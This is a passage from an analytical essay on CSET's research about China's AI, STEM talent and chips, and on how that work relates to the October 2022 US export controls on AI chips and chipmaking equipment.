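William Hannas, the former CIA analyst on the founding team, has worked with Huey-meei Chang and others on a different question, whether China might reach AGI by a route that Americans are not watching. Their *China AI-Brain Research* (2020) described a national effort to combine AI with neuroscience. They recommended that the US government set up an organization to monitor foreign science through public sources.

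*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by Hannas and others, drew on public statements by leading Chinese scientists, their research and government announcements. It argued that American and European companies had bet very heavily on language models and would have little to fall back on if that bet failed, while China was funding both language models and several alternatives, some inspired by the brain. Another report that year described the city of Wuhan's plan to use AI throughout its industry and administration, so that AI systems could learn from the physical world and perhaps become more general.

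Of CSET's work on China, this paper comes closest to the race narrative, because its authors fear that China could reach AGI first. That doesn't mean they think the winner would dominate the world. As is usual with open-source intelligence, the official plans and scientists' statements are good evidence of what China is trying to do, but they don't show that its approach will work.

### Counting doctorates

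CSET's best-known numbers about talent come from Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues' *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021). They projected that in 2025 Chinese universities would award 77,179 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and American universities 39,959. In 2000, American universities had awarded twice as many as Chinese ones.

For every 100 students who entered a Chinese doctoral program, about 93 doctorates followed six years later, so CSET projected China's doctorates by multiplying the number of students entering in 2019 by that ratio. The United States does not publish the same data, so CSET assumed that US doctorates would grow at the recent rate of enrollment growth, 2.85 percent a year. Voronoi's later *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S* gives more than 50,000 Chinese doctorates for 2022, compared with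 the projected 55,396, but the comparison is only approximate because Voronoi seems to count fields differently.

The comparison depends heavily on which fields count as STEM. Zwetsloot and colleagues included medicine and left out the social sciences, but they also published figures under another common definition that does the reverse. Under that definition, the United States was still ahead in 2019, by 43,398 doctorates to 41,890, and China's projected lead in 2025 is 24 percent rather than 93 percent. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so even on the main figures it would produce only about half as many STEM doctorates per person.

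CSET tried to answer the objection that many Chinese degrees are of poor quality. About 45 percent of China's doctoral graduates came from its 42 most elite universities, and universities under the central government accounted for most of the recent growth. But some studies suggested that most Chinese doctoral graduates did little or no research in their jobs, though fewer than half of American doctoral graduates did research in theirs. None of these figures is specific to AI.

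CSET quotes Emily Weinstein, a co-author, as saying that a country can publish as many research papers as it likes and still fail to commercialize the technology. Doctorates are a flawed measure of power for the same reason, because they count what goes into research rather than its results.

Even so, the authors concluded that the gap "could undermine U.S. long-term economic and national security". Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) quoted that warning and led with the news that the gap would widen. The brief contains no formal recommendations, but its section on foreign students suggests one.

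### Who stays, and who might be a spy

Foreign students earned about 42 percent of American STEM doctorates between 2010 and 2019, while in China they made up about 7 percent of doctoral students. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that at least 75 percent of the foreign graduates in the United States stayed for ten years or more.

This makes the brief's most dramatic comparison misleading. China's projected lead rises to more than three to one without foreign students at American universities, but thousands of them will probably spend their scientific careers in the United States. If three quarters of the foreign students stay, the lead is only a little over two to one. The brief itself called the ability to attract such people a key strategic advantage.

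Competition with China thus became an argument for immigration. Zwetsloot (2021) argued in the subtitle of *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, a report for the think tank CSIS, that without STEM immigration reform the United States "Will Not Stay ahead of China". Three years earlier, he had joined Toner and Ding in warning against exaggerating Chinese advantages. The two positions are compatible, because he could think China was weaker than people feared and still think America was wasting its greatest advantage. But he used the rivalry in his title to promote the policy, which might well persuade members of Congress who had little interest in immigration.

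Countries can also compete for talent without being enemies. For one study of immigration policy, CSET chose four friendly countries, Britain, Canada, France and Australia, as America's competitors for AI specialists, in order to learn from their policies.

A second line of research treated openness as a vulnerability. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, September 2019) examined how China obtains AI technology from abroad. Imbrie and colleagues later described Chinese programs that recruit scientists overseas, such as the Thousand Talents Plan, and mentioned estimates of dozens or even hundreds of recruiting bases abroad. In this research, a Chinese doctoral student in California may be a channel through which knowledge leaves the United States, while the research on immigration presents the same student as someone the country should try to keep.

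CSET's papers usually combined the two views by recommending broad openness and narrow screening. Imbrie and colleagues wanted more permanent residence permits and a clear path to citizenship for recent graduates, along with better visa screening to catch a "small number of bad actors". This advice is coherent if the number is small and officials can identify the right people. It is less useful to a politician who wants a simple answer, and the two recommendations had very different outcomes.

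In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. President Biden kept the ban. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted many foreign scientists with doctorates from the annual limits on permanent residence, but Congress left the exemption out of the final CHIPS and Science Act. In an October 2023 order on AI, Biden told agencies to make visas easier for AI specialists to get. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

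Later that year, ITIF's *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) cited the widening gap in doctorates to criticize cuts to research funding and the revocation of visas. Days later, Trump moved policy further from what Zwetsloot had recommended by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

CSET deserves little credit or blame for these decisions, since universities, technology companies and the FBI had been making the same arguments for years. But the episode is relevant to the charge against Open Philanthropy. Congress and two presidents found it easier to keep people out than to let more in, and a writer who cites the rivalry with China to win support for immigration cannot control which policy readers will think the rivalry justifies.

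### How the work reads in 2026

CSET continued its military research with a 2025 study of nearly 3,000 PLA contract awards. Toner told ChinaTalk that state-owned companies won the largest awards, but private companies and universities won most of the total number. Cole McFaul, one of the analysts, told the Wall Street Journal that the "sheer ambition" of the Chinese effort was surprising. According to CSET, he also thought the range of technologies showed how little the United States could do to constrain China's military modernization. This view is more pessimistic about American leverage than *Harnessed Lightning* was. Bresnick described Washington's choice as one between investing more at home, sanctioning more Chinese institutions and preserving limited cooperation.

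The hearings and articles in which CSET staff present this work increasingly assume a contest between the US and China. According to CSET, Toner testified in April 2026 at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". Senators chose the title, and a witness may use such a hearing to correct them. In August, Bresnick wrote a Barron's essay, *How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands*, about an administration that wants to sell AI and chips abroad while protecting national security. The headline criticizes American policy, but for helping China.

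Toner remains critical of how others use the rivalry. She told ChinaTalk that the American AI industry now cites competition with China to justify everything from faster data center permits to avoiding regulation. In her view, the rivalry was never about AI, since security officials had already organized their work around China and AI was one part of it. She also said that attempts at dialogue about a race to superintelligence fail because the two sides do not agree on what the problem is.

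### Eight publications compared

The table lists eight publications on China and talent by CSET's researchers. These are only a selection of CSET's output, so the table cannot show what share of the work was reassuring or alarming. Zwetsloot published his report on immigration with CSIS, and Toner, Xiao and Ding published their essay in Foreign Affairs.

| Publication | How strong is China? | Advice to Washington | Is there a race? |
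|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold, 2019 | Public spending on AI research is far below popular claims and of the same order as America's | None | No |
| Imbrie and colleagues, 2020 | Rising fast, but neither country clearly leads | Fund research, including safety; welcome foreign talent; use chip controls with care | Doubts the comparison with the space race and warns of arms racing |
| CSET on four countries' immigration policies | Not the subject | Learn from other countries how to attract AI specialists | No; the competitors are friendly countries |
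| Zwetsloot and colleagues on doctorates, 2021 | Nearly twice as many STEM doctorates by 2025 | No formal advice; stresses the value of foreign graduates | "High-stakes" competition, but no finish line |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2021 | Military AI spending roughly equal to America's | Points to gaps in export controls | Military competition, but no finish line |
| Zwetsloot on immigration, 2021 | Likely to overtake a United States that does not reform | Admit more foreign scientists and engineers | A competition to win |
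| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | Years behind in language models | Regulate AI | Rejects fear of China as a reason not to regulate |
| Hannas and colleagues on language models, 2025 | Pursuing several routes to general AI | Warns against relying on language models alone | Comes close, with general AI as the goal |

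## What did CSET propose on chips, and why?

CSET's researchers wanted the United States and its allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, but to keep selling it the chips themselves. China would then have to go on buying chips from democracies, which could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies. The researchers thought this power might also help restrain unsafe AI projects, but they wrote far more about military strength, human rights and American leadership than about safety.

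CSET took this position almost as soon as it opened. In November 2018, the Commerce Department announced that it was considering export controls on emerging technologies, including AI. Matheny (2019) replied for CSET on January 10, seven weeks before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. He advised against controls on AI chips and most AI software, and recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. The founders therefore seem to have brought the idea with them to CSET. Officials were also asking about export controls before CSET had published any research.

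### Why chips rather than software?

Ben Buchanan divided modern AI into data, algorithms and computing power in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020). To build GPT-3, for example, OpenAI reduced almost a trillion words to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. A government that wants to limit who can build such systems could try to restrict any of the three.

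In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn, another CSET researcher, argued against controlling exports of most data and algorithms. He pointed out that export rules cannot withdraw what is already online. Researchers publish the main algorithms, and companies such as Google and Facebook give away their software for building AI because they gain when others use it. American law can also treat sharing controlled technical data with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so broad controls on AI could shut foreign researchers out of American laboratories or persuade them to work elsewhere. Flynn also feared that AI researchers would find such rules unjustified and become less willing to work with the government.

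He did support controls on software built for specific harmful uses, such as censorship or surveillance, and on militarily sensitive data. Existing rules covered most of this, and he wanted only modest extensions.

Chips can't be downloaded, but to justify targeting them, CSET also had to show that older chips are a poor substitute and that China could not easily make new ones itself.

### What it costs to use old chips

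Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained the cost of older chips in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020). Part of a modern AI chip's advantage comes from newer factories, which make smaller transistors (the chip's switches). The rest comes from a design specialized for AI, such as one that calculates with less precise numbers.

Khan put figures on both in a short companion paper, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020). Over a typical life of three years, a chip made with the newest technology is at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar chip made with old technology. For training AI, a specialized design is 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as an ordinary one. Multiplying the two gives a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

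If training a model costs $10 million on new AI chips, it would cost at least $100 million on AI chips made with old technology, and between $1 billion and $100 billion on ordinary chips made with old technology. Much of the extra cost of old technology is electricity. Khan and Mann wrote that training a leading algorithm could already cost $100 million and take a month, so they considered it virtually impossible to keep up without the newest AI chips.

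But the largest of these figures exaggerate what China would lose if it could not buy new machines. Chinese engineers could still design AI chips and have an older factory make them, as long as they had the American design software they used. They would lose only the advantage of newer manufacturing.

Khan estimated the size of that loss in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer technology. In early 2021 the newest generation was 5 nm, and China could make small quantities of chips at 14 nm. The table gives Khan's estimates for four possible cutoffs. The second column compares the cost of chips just outside each cutoff with the cost of 5 nm chips.

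| Allies deny equipment for | Cost of using the chips China could still make | Projected Chinese market for this equipment in 2021 | Khan's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times as high | $9.6 billion | The boldest option, but of limited early effect because China already had many such factories |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times as high | $7.5 billion | Highly effective at least in the near term |
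| 16 nm and below | 5 times as high | $1.1 billion | Highly effective for longer, at little cost to sellers |
| 5 nm and below | Less than twice as high | $0 | A fallback that might have too little effect |

At these rates the $10 million job would cost $250 million under the strictest cutoff and $50 million under the 16 nm one. Costs that high would badly hurt a company that uses AI on a large scale, but a government might still pay them for a few military projects, and military use was one of CSET's main worries. Khan saw part of this problem and wanted to keep controls on certain machines suited to small batches, because China could use them to make chips for its military.

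### Why the machines?

Photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, were central to CSET's plan. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified them as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips at 45 nm and below. Only two companies, ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan, sold machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below. ASML alone made the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Flynn reported that one company made a few dozen photolithography machines a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with demand.

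China made only about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade, because it lacked skilled workers and the technology was complex. Stealing the machines would not help much, since they are large, fragile and hard to run without the seller's engineers.

Khan and Flynn turned this into a detailed proposal in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which CSET published with the Brookings Institution. The allies already required licenses to export photolithography equipment that could make chips at 45 nm or below, but they usually granted the licenses. Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to deny them, and also wanted tighter controls on other machines that only a few allied countries made.

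They had some evidence that this would work. In 2018 the United States restricted sales to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion factory. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff at once, and Jinhua halted operations. In 2019, after pressure from the Trump administration, the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's license to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Khan and Flynn called this a commendable start, so on this point they were asking Washington to extend a policy it had already begun.

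Khan and Flynn projected that if the allies adopted the plan, Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when adjusted for quality. The adjusted figure counts transistors rather than silicon wafers, so it gives more weight to advanced factories.

The fall to 0.2 percent depends on generous assumptions. The projection treats every factory as if it made only the smallest transistors it supported or planned to support, and Khan and Flynn admitted that much of China's 14 nm capacity was still an aspiration. It also assumes that Chinese companies could not keep their existing machines running without foreign help. It leaves out foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and TSMC, which Khan and Flynn suggested the allies might let keep operating but not expand. They calculated in a note that the quality-adjusted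 share of all factories in China would then fall only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent.

The proposal was also broader than its title suggests. Chipmakers had been mass-producing 45 nm chips since 2007, so the ban would have covered machines for making chips 13 years behind the newest. Khan's 2021 brief still included this cutoff, but he thought 28 nm or 16 nm would work better for longer.

### Why keep selling the chips?

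CSET's researchers thought that banning chip exports to China would help China's chip industry by giving it customers. Matheny and Flynn both cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. They said that when American export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, China used its own, and less than a year and a half later the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Intel had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese engineers had gained experience. Flynn added that a Chinese factory might have made the processors with imported American equipment. He saw this as a reason to control the equipment first.

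A ban on machines would instead force Chinese companies to buy their chips from factories in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Those factories would grow and buy the machines that Chinese factories no longer could. Khan and Flynn therefore expected the equipment makers to lose little or no revenue in the long run. This argument works only if the allies keep selling chips to China, because part of the demand for the machines would disappear if they stopped.

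Khan made the financial case for chip sales to China more directly in 2021. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its own chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. A broad ban on these sales could severely harm American chipmakers, which needed the revenue, and give their Chinese rivals a market worth far more than their subsidies.

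CSET's advice changed over these two years, as the table shows.

| Text | On chipmaking equipment | On chips |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Control it | Do not control AI chips at present |
| Flynn, February 2020 | Control it strictly, and before chips | Control only particular uses and users; anything broader will backfire unless equipment controls come first |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Deny photolithography equipment for 45 nm and below, and tighten controls on other machines | Sell for peaceful commercial use, but not to the military or for state surveillance |
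| Khan, January 2021 | Deny advanced equipment, together with some materials and software | Sell for civilian use, but not to the state, supercomputing bodies, human rights violators or partners of the military |

Matheny had treated controls on AI chips as a mistake, at least for the time being. By 2021 Khan was describing several ways to impose them, though he still wanted them narrow. He suggested allies with advanced factories could control chip exports together. If they would not, the United States could use the foreign direct product rule instead. He also wanted cloud companies to vet customers who rented very large amounts of compute, since a Chinese buyer could otherwise use a shell company to rent chips it was not allowed to import.

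Government policy probably influenced this change. In 2020 the United States had used an expanded version of the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had complied. Khan cited this as proof that the rule worked. He still preferred agreement with allies and recommended using the rule only for major security risks.

Other specialists doubted that controls could hold China back for long. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China, whose decades of investment and strong workforce would eventually make it a chip producer. Khan could accept much of this, since he also opposed broad unilateral controls and was mainly concerned with the newest chips, while CSIS was predicting that China would make basic ones. The CSIS objection is stronger against the 45 nm cutoff that he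 and Flynn had proposed, which would also have affected fairly basic production.

### What were the controls for?

CSET's researchers gave several reasons for keeping China dependent. Matheny and Flynn both warned of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI. Khan and Flynn worried about advanced weapons and about technology for surveillance and oppression. In 2021 Khan added that the United States and its allies needed a secure supply of chips, since American companies such as Nvidia relied on foreign factories they might lose access to in a crisis.

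Khan wrote that governments should not use export controls for purely economic purposes. Yet he wanted the controls to encourage new factories in the United States and allied countries, and he suggested offering to relax them if China cut its chip subsidies. That offer is hard to reconcile with the security case, because if selling the machines would endanger the world, lower Chinese subsidies would not make it safe.

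The clearest version of the safety argument is a one-page proposal in Khan's 2021 brief. Sellers would first report who in "countries of concern" was buying AI chips, and how many. The United States and its allies could then cut off chip supplies to military projects, and to developers who were building or using AI unsafely in ways that might start a race to the bottom, in which competitors neglect safety to keep up. Khan thought the United States could run this system alone if necessary.

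This was closer to Open Philanthropy's original concern than anything in Matheny's letter or Flynn's paper. But Danzig had thought the race itself was dangerous and wanted the United States to work with its opponents. Khan warned that China might use technology made possible by advanced chips to start arms races, and he wanted to prevent this by controlling the supply of those chips.

None of the first three texts in the table proposes working with China on AI safety. Khan's main recommendations in 2021 include negotiating with Beijing, but over subsidies. CSET and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that strategic competition could push countries to deploy systems they had not tested and did not understand, which could lead to accidents and unintended escalation. The chip proposals do not explain how the United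 States itself would resist this pressure.

### Could dependence have made AI safer?

The two aims can fit together. A country that buys its chips abroad has to reveal something about its largest AI projects, and its suppliers can withhold chips from a reckless project. Someone who doubts that governments will agree on safety rules might reasonably prefer this leverage to an unenforceable treaty. The leverage could also support a treaty, if the suppliers promised a steady flow of chips to countries that followed common rules.

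CSET's researchers did not develop the plan that far. Khan did not say what would count as unsafe AI, who would decide, or how a developer could get its chip supply restored. The monitoring he proposed would also have covered only countries of concern. American companies could take part in a race to the bottom too, and those that neglected safety would still have had all the chips they could afford.

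The ban on machines also gave China little reason to cooperate. The allies could make chip sales depend on China's conduct, but they would have denied it the machines however carefully it behaved. China's obvious response would be to build its own machines, which would also free its chip supply from the allies' control. Khan warned that if the allies restricted only photolithography, China could spend billions of dollars a year on replacing it. He saw an advantage in restricting many kinds of machines at once, because that might persuade Beijing that the task was hopeless. Such broad restrictions might delay China for years, but they would also confirm that the United States wanted to hold it back.

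The plan also depended on telling civilian buyers from military ones. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and few of the military suppliers in *Harnessed Lightning* were on American control lists. If officials cannot tell which customers are harmless, they have to accept that some chips will reach the military or stop selling to everyone. In October 2022, Washington chose a broad ban on the most advanced AI chips. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the ban applied to any buyer in China, even for harmless commercial uses. The United States could therefore no longer deter bad behavior by threatening to cut off those chips.

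## How much of the October 2022 export controls came from CSET?

Several of the officials who planned the October 7, 2022 rule came from CSET, as did much of the reasoning behind the rule's limits on chipmaking equipment. But the first Trump administration had already used export controls against Chinese technology companies, and a congressional commission had recommended going further. The most surprising part of the rule, a ban on selling advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, went against the advice in CSET's papers. Without CSET, the United States would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, though later and less skillfully, but it is harder to say whether it would have banned the chips.

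Most of the evidence comes from people who worked on the rule. Berman and Chen interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Chivvis and Hsia conducted their own interviews for the Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026).

The two accounts agree that CSET was important, but they are not fully independent. Chivvis and Hsia cite The Wire China when they say that CSET had been drafting proposals for chip controls. Much of their reporting on the White House's thinking comes from a few of its former officials, who know best what happened but also have reason to remember their policy as well planned.

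### What the rule restricted

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, analyzed the rule within days in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rule stopped sales to China of chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because of the second condition, the rule covered the chips that developers link together in data centers but not those in video game consoles, which work alone.

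The rule also stopped sales to China of American equipment for making logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, at about 16 nm and below. It set separate limits for memory chips. It cut off American components for chipmaking equipment to keep China from building its own. It also applied the foreign direct product rule, so a factory in Taiwan that used American machines could no longer make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer.

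Sellers could still apply for licenses, but officials would deny them by default. For SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, the rule blocked even some older equipment. Allen concluded that Washington wanted to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business.

### Controls before Biden

In 2019 the Trump administration put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, which lists foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Allen told The Wire China that the result was humbling. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports, and the restriction hurt Huawei far less than officials had promised.

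The administration responded in 2020 with the expanded foreign direct product rule. It also put SMIC on the Entity List, and had already pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced machines. By the time Biden took office, the US had used most of the tools that his administration would combine in 2022, but only against particular companies and one kind of machine. The 2022 rule applied to all of China.

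Matheny had recommended equipment controls in January 2019, before most of these measures. But neither interview-based account credits CSET with the measures, and the government also influenced the analysts. Chris McGuire, who was leading research at the National Security Commission on AI, told The Wire China that he and others had noticed the chokepoint in the chip supply chain. He said the Trump administration then showed that the government had the legal tools to exploit it.

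Congress had created the Commission to study how AI could strengthen national security, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics, according to the summary of chapter 13 on NSCAI's site. It also recommended controls on exports of semiconductor technology to China, according to European Sanctions' *US Commission recommends enhanced China semi-conductor export controls* (2021).

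The Commission was partly linked to CSET through Matheny, who was a commissioner, as the socialist magazine Jacobin pointed out in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). But he was only one of the commissioners, who approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The research staff worked under McGuire, who had come from the State Department.

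### From CSET to the White House

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through these policies. By 2021, people from both had joined the administration.

Matheny oversaw technology policy across the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, who had also been at CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. One former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Several former officials described him as a key architect of the controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate.

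Saif Khan joined the NSC in April 2021, according to Jacobin, a month after calling for chip controls in Senate testimony. Ben Buchanan also went to the White House, but neither account describes his part in the rule in detail.

McGuire joined the same NSC team from the Commission. Chivvis and Hsia report that McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics staff, led the search for supply-chain chokepoints and the legal means of using them. This was the technical core of the policy, so it matters that McGuire, one of the two named leaders, did not come from CSET. The Wire China's list of new officials could easily mislead readers on this point because it ends with McGuire "and other CSET alumni".

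According to The Wire China, work began during Biden's transition, when the group was told to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. Berman and Chen do not identify who gave the instructions. If it was someone senior, Biden's team may have hired people from CSET partly because it already wanted what they had proposed.

By the summer of 2021, Chhabra's office had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the cabinet-level Principals Committee had approved it. A first plan was ready late that year. According to The Wire China, national security adviser Jake Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the government should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia. The China plan was therefore far enough along by December 2021 to serve as a model for another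 policy, ten months before it became public.

The NSC's reasoning resembled CSET's in one central respect. Officials believed AI capabilities rose steeply with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. Khan and Mann had argued in 2020 that developers could hardly keep up without the newest AI chips. But the NSC also had informal contacts with leading AI companies, and it worked with the Pentagon, which worried that the Chinese military was catching up. Chivvis and Hsia add that Biden's officials saw the controls as a way to win a race to AGI, but their note cites a readout of a Biden-Xi meeting and links to a McKinsey explainer, which is weak evidence of what the officials believed.

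People who had not come from CSET made the final decision. Sullivan backed the plan, and Biden had approved it by early 2022. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow and "surgical". On economic and technological competition with China in general, he told his staff to "go for the jugular". A president with these views would probably have listened to someone else's plan for export controls if CSET had never written one.

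### Resistance inside and outside the government

Nearly everyone in the administration agreed that some controls were necessary, but they disagreed on how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, and the State and Energy Departments were on one side. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were on the other, and the Treasury objected most loudly.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. A former Treasury official told Chivvis and Hsia that his colleagues expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. In their view, Washington would have more leverage in negotiations if Chinese AI ran on American chips, whereas a China without access to those chips would build its own industry and might end up just as capable but less dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned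 toward the same position.

CSET's researchers had made much the same case for selling chips to Chinese civilians, but they had combined it with denying China the machines for making them. So on chip sales, the former CSET researchers in the White House faced opponents whose view was closer to CSET's published advice than the administration's eventual policy was.

Their side replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so continued sales would not keep China dependent. CSET's research also helped answer the claim that China would catch up regardless. According to Chivvis and Hsia, work by CSET and the Commission showed that China would find it very hard to make its own chips, mainly because it lacked the expertise to build chipmaking equipment. This is the most specific effect on the debate that either account attributes to CSET's research rather than to its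 former staff.

The Commerce Department was also divided. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau that issued the rule, had a long career as a defense official, according to The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He later defended the decision to act before the allies had agreed.

Chip designers fought the controls hardest. An NSC official described the lobbying by Nvidia and others as a "scorched-earth campaign". Chivvis and Hsia write that chipmaking equipment companies were more supportive because they depended less on China, but The Wire China reports that the three largest American ones complained that the rule disadvantaged them against foreign rivals. The explanation about dependence is also doubtful, because China was already the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment by late 2018, according to Khan and Flynn.

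Biden sided with the NSC, but the dispute delayed the rule and made the administration more cautious about introducing it. Negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan were also slow. Meanwhile Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On August 2, 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. Later that month, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licenses to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. One former official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the October rule. Another told The Wire China that the rule was not a direct response to the exercises, which had only made existing plans more urgent. Biden had approved the controls months before, so the visit explains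 their timing much better than their content.

### How the rule differed from CSET's advice

The table compares the rule with the advice that CSET's researchers had published, mostly Khan's policy brief of January 2021.

| Subject | CSET's published advice | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Deny it to China, with possible cutoffs from 45 nm to 5 nm | Denied American equipment for logic chips at about 16 nm and below, and for advanced memory chips |
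| Components for Chinese equipment makers | Control parts for the most advanced lithography machines | Cut off a wide range of American components |
| AI chips | Sell them to civilians, but not to the military or other dangerous users | Denied the most powerful ones to every buyer in China |
| Chips made abroad | Prefer agreement with allies, and use the foreign direct product rule sparingly | Used the foreign direct product rule from the start |
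| Allies | Restrict equipment together | Acted first and kept negotiating |

The rule matches CSET's advice most closely on equipment. Its 16 nm cutoff was one Khan had favored. He had also suggested denying equipment to any company that owned an advanced factory, in case it moved machines there from an older one. Allen's description of SMIC's 14 nm line shows that the rule treated SMIC in a similar way. These similarities do not prove that Khan's brief was the source, since McGuire's staff at the Commission had studied the same supply chain. But Khan had published these options less than two years before the rule, and he was working at the NSC while officials drafted it.

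The administration clearly departed from CSET's advice in *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* by acting before the allies. Khan had written that governments should apply such controls jointly or not at all. The NZ Herald reported that the administration acted "without public measures from allies". Officials said some allies wanted similar rules but feared Chinese retaliation.

One of Khan's arguments could support this approach. He had suggested that if the United States put more "skin in the game" by restricting its own equipment, it would invite the Dutch and the Japanese to restrict theirs. In October 2022 Estevez used the same phrase and gave the same reason for going first, though the phrase is too common to prove that he took it from Khan. Khan was also arguing for a joint agreement, whereas the administration used the same reasoning to justify acting without one.

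#### Extending the plan to AI chips

The instructions during the transition concerned equipment. The Wire China describes the later inclusion of AI chips as a critical extension of the plan, but neither account names who first proposed it. The addition shocked the industry, and Doug O'Laughlin, who heads the consultancy SemiAnalysis, called the complete end to AI chip sales one of the biggest surprises.

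CSET's chip papers had argued for narrow controls, partly to protect the revenue of American chipmakers. Allen's analysis suggests why officials chose a broad ban instead. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but the Chinese military kept getting them through shell companies and using them in new supercomputers. Allen reads the 2022 rule as a sign that the Biden administration had given up on separating military buyers from civilian ones, since China deliberately joins the two through its policy of military-civil fusion.

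Matheny and Flynn had warned, based on what appears to be the same restriction, that chip bans help China's own industry. Biden's officials apparently concluded instead that China can get around partial bans.

Flynn had made an exception for broad chip controls that followed controls on equipment. The 2022 rule imposed both together, so Chinese chip designers would gain customers but struggle to find a factory to make their advanced chips. Allen made this point against critics who thought the ban on Nvidia's chips would only help Chinese competitors. Flynn's paper therefore gave some support to a combined policy, although he had not recommended one. The rule did not address Khan's worry about American chipmakers' revenue.

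Some of CSET's other research supported the broad ban better than its chip papers did. *Harnessed Lightning* found in 2021 that few of the Chinese military's AI suppliers were on American control lists. According to CSET's *U.S. Tightens Chip Export Rules to China, Hitting Nvidia and AMD*, Nikkei Asia later cited a CSET finding that the military depended on American technology for its AI chips. An official who read this work could reasonably doubt that the targeted controls Khan had recommended would be enough.

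#### As large a lead as possible

Sullivan announced the other big change in a speech on September 16, 2022. The United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips and some other technologies. He said this was no longer enough and the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Under the older policy, China could buy better technology as the frontier advanced. If the best factories moved from 7 nm to 5 nm, for example, officials could allow exports of technology previously considered too advanced to sell. The new policy ended the expectation that controls would loosen in this way.

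Chivvis and Hsia attribute the change to how developers combine chips. Officials feared that China could soon match the computing power of advanced chips by using many older ones, especially if it accepted the extra cost and electricity use. Chivvis and Hsia cite an interview and Khan and Mann's 2020 paper on AI chips as support. But Khan and Mann had concluded that older chips were a poor substitute, so their paper supports the officials' fear only if one assumes that Beijing would pay almost any price.

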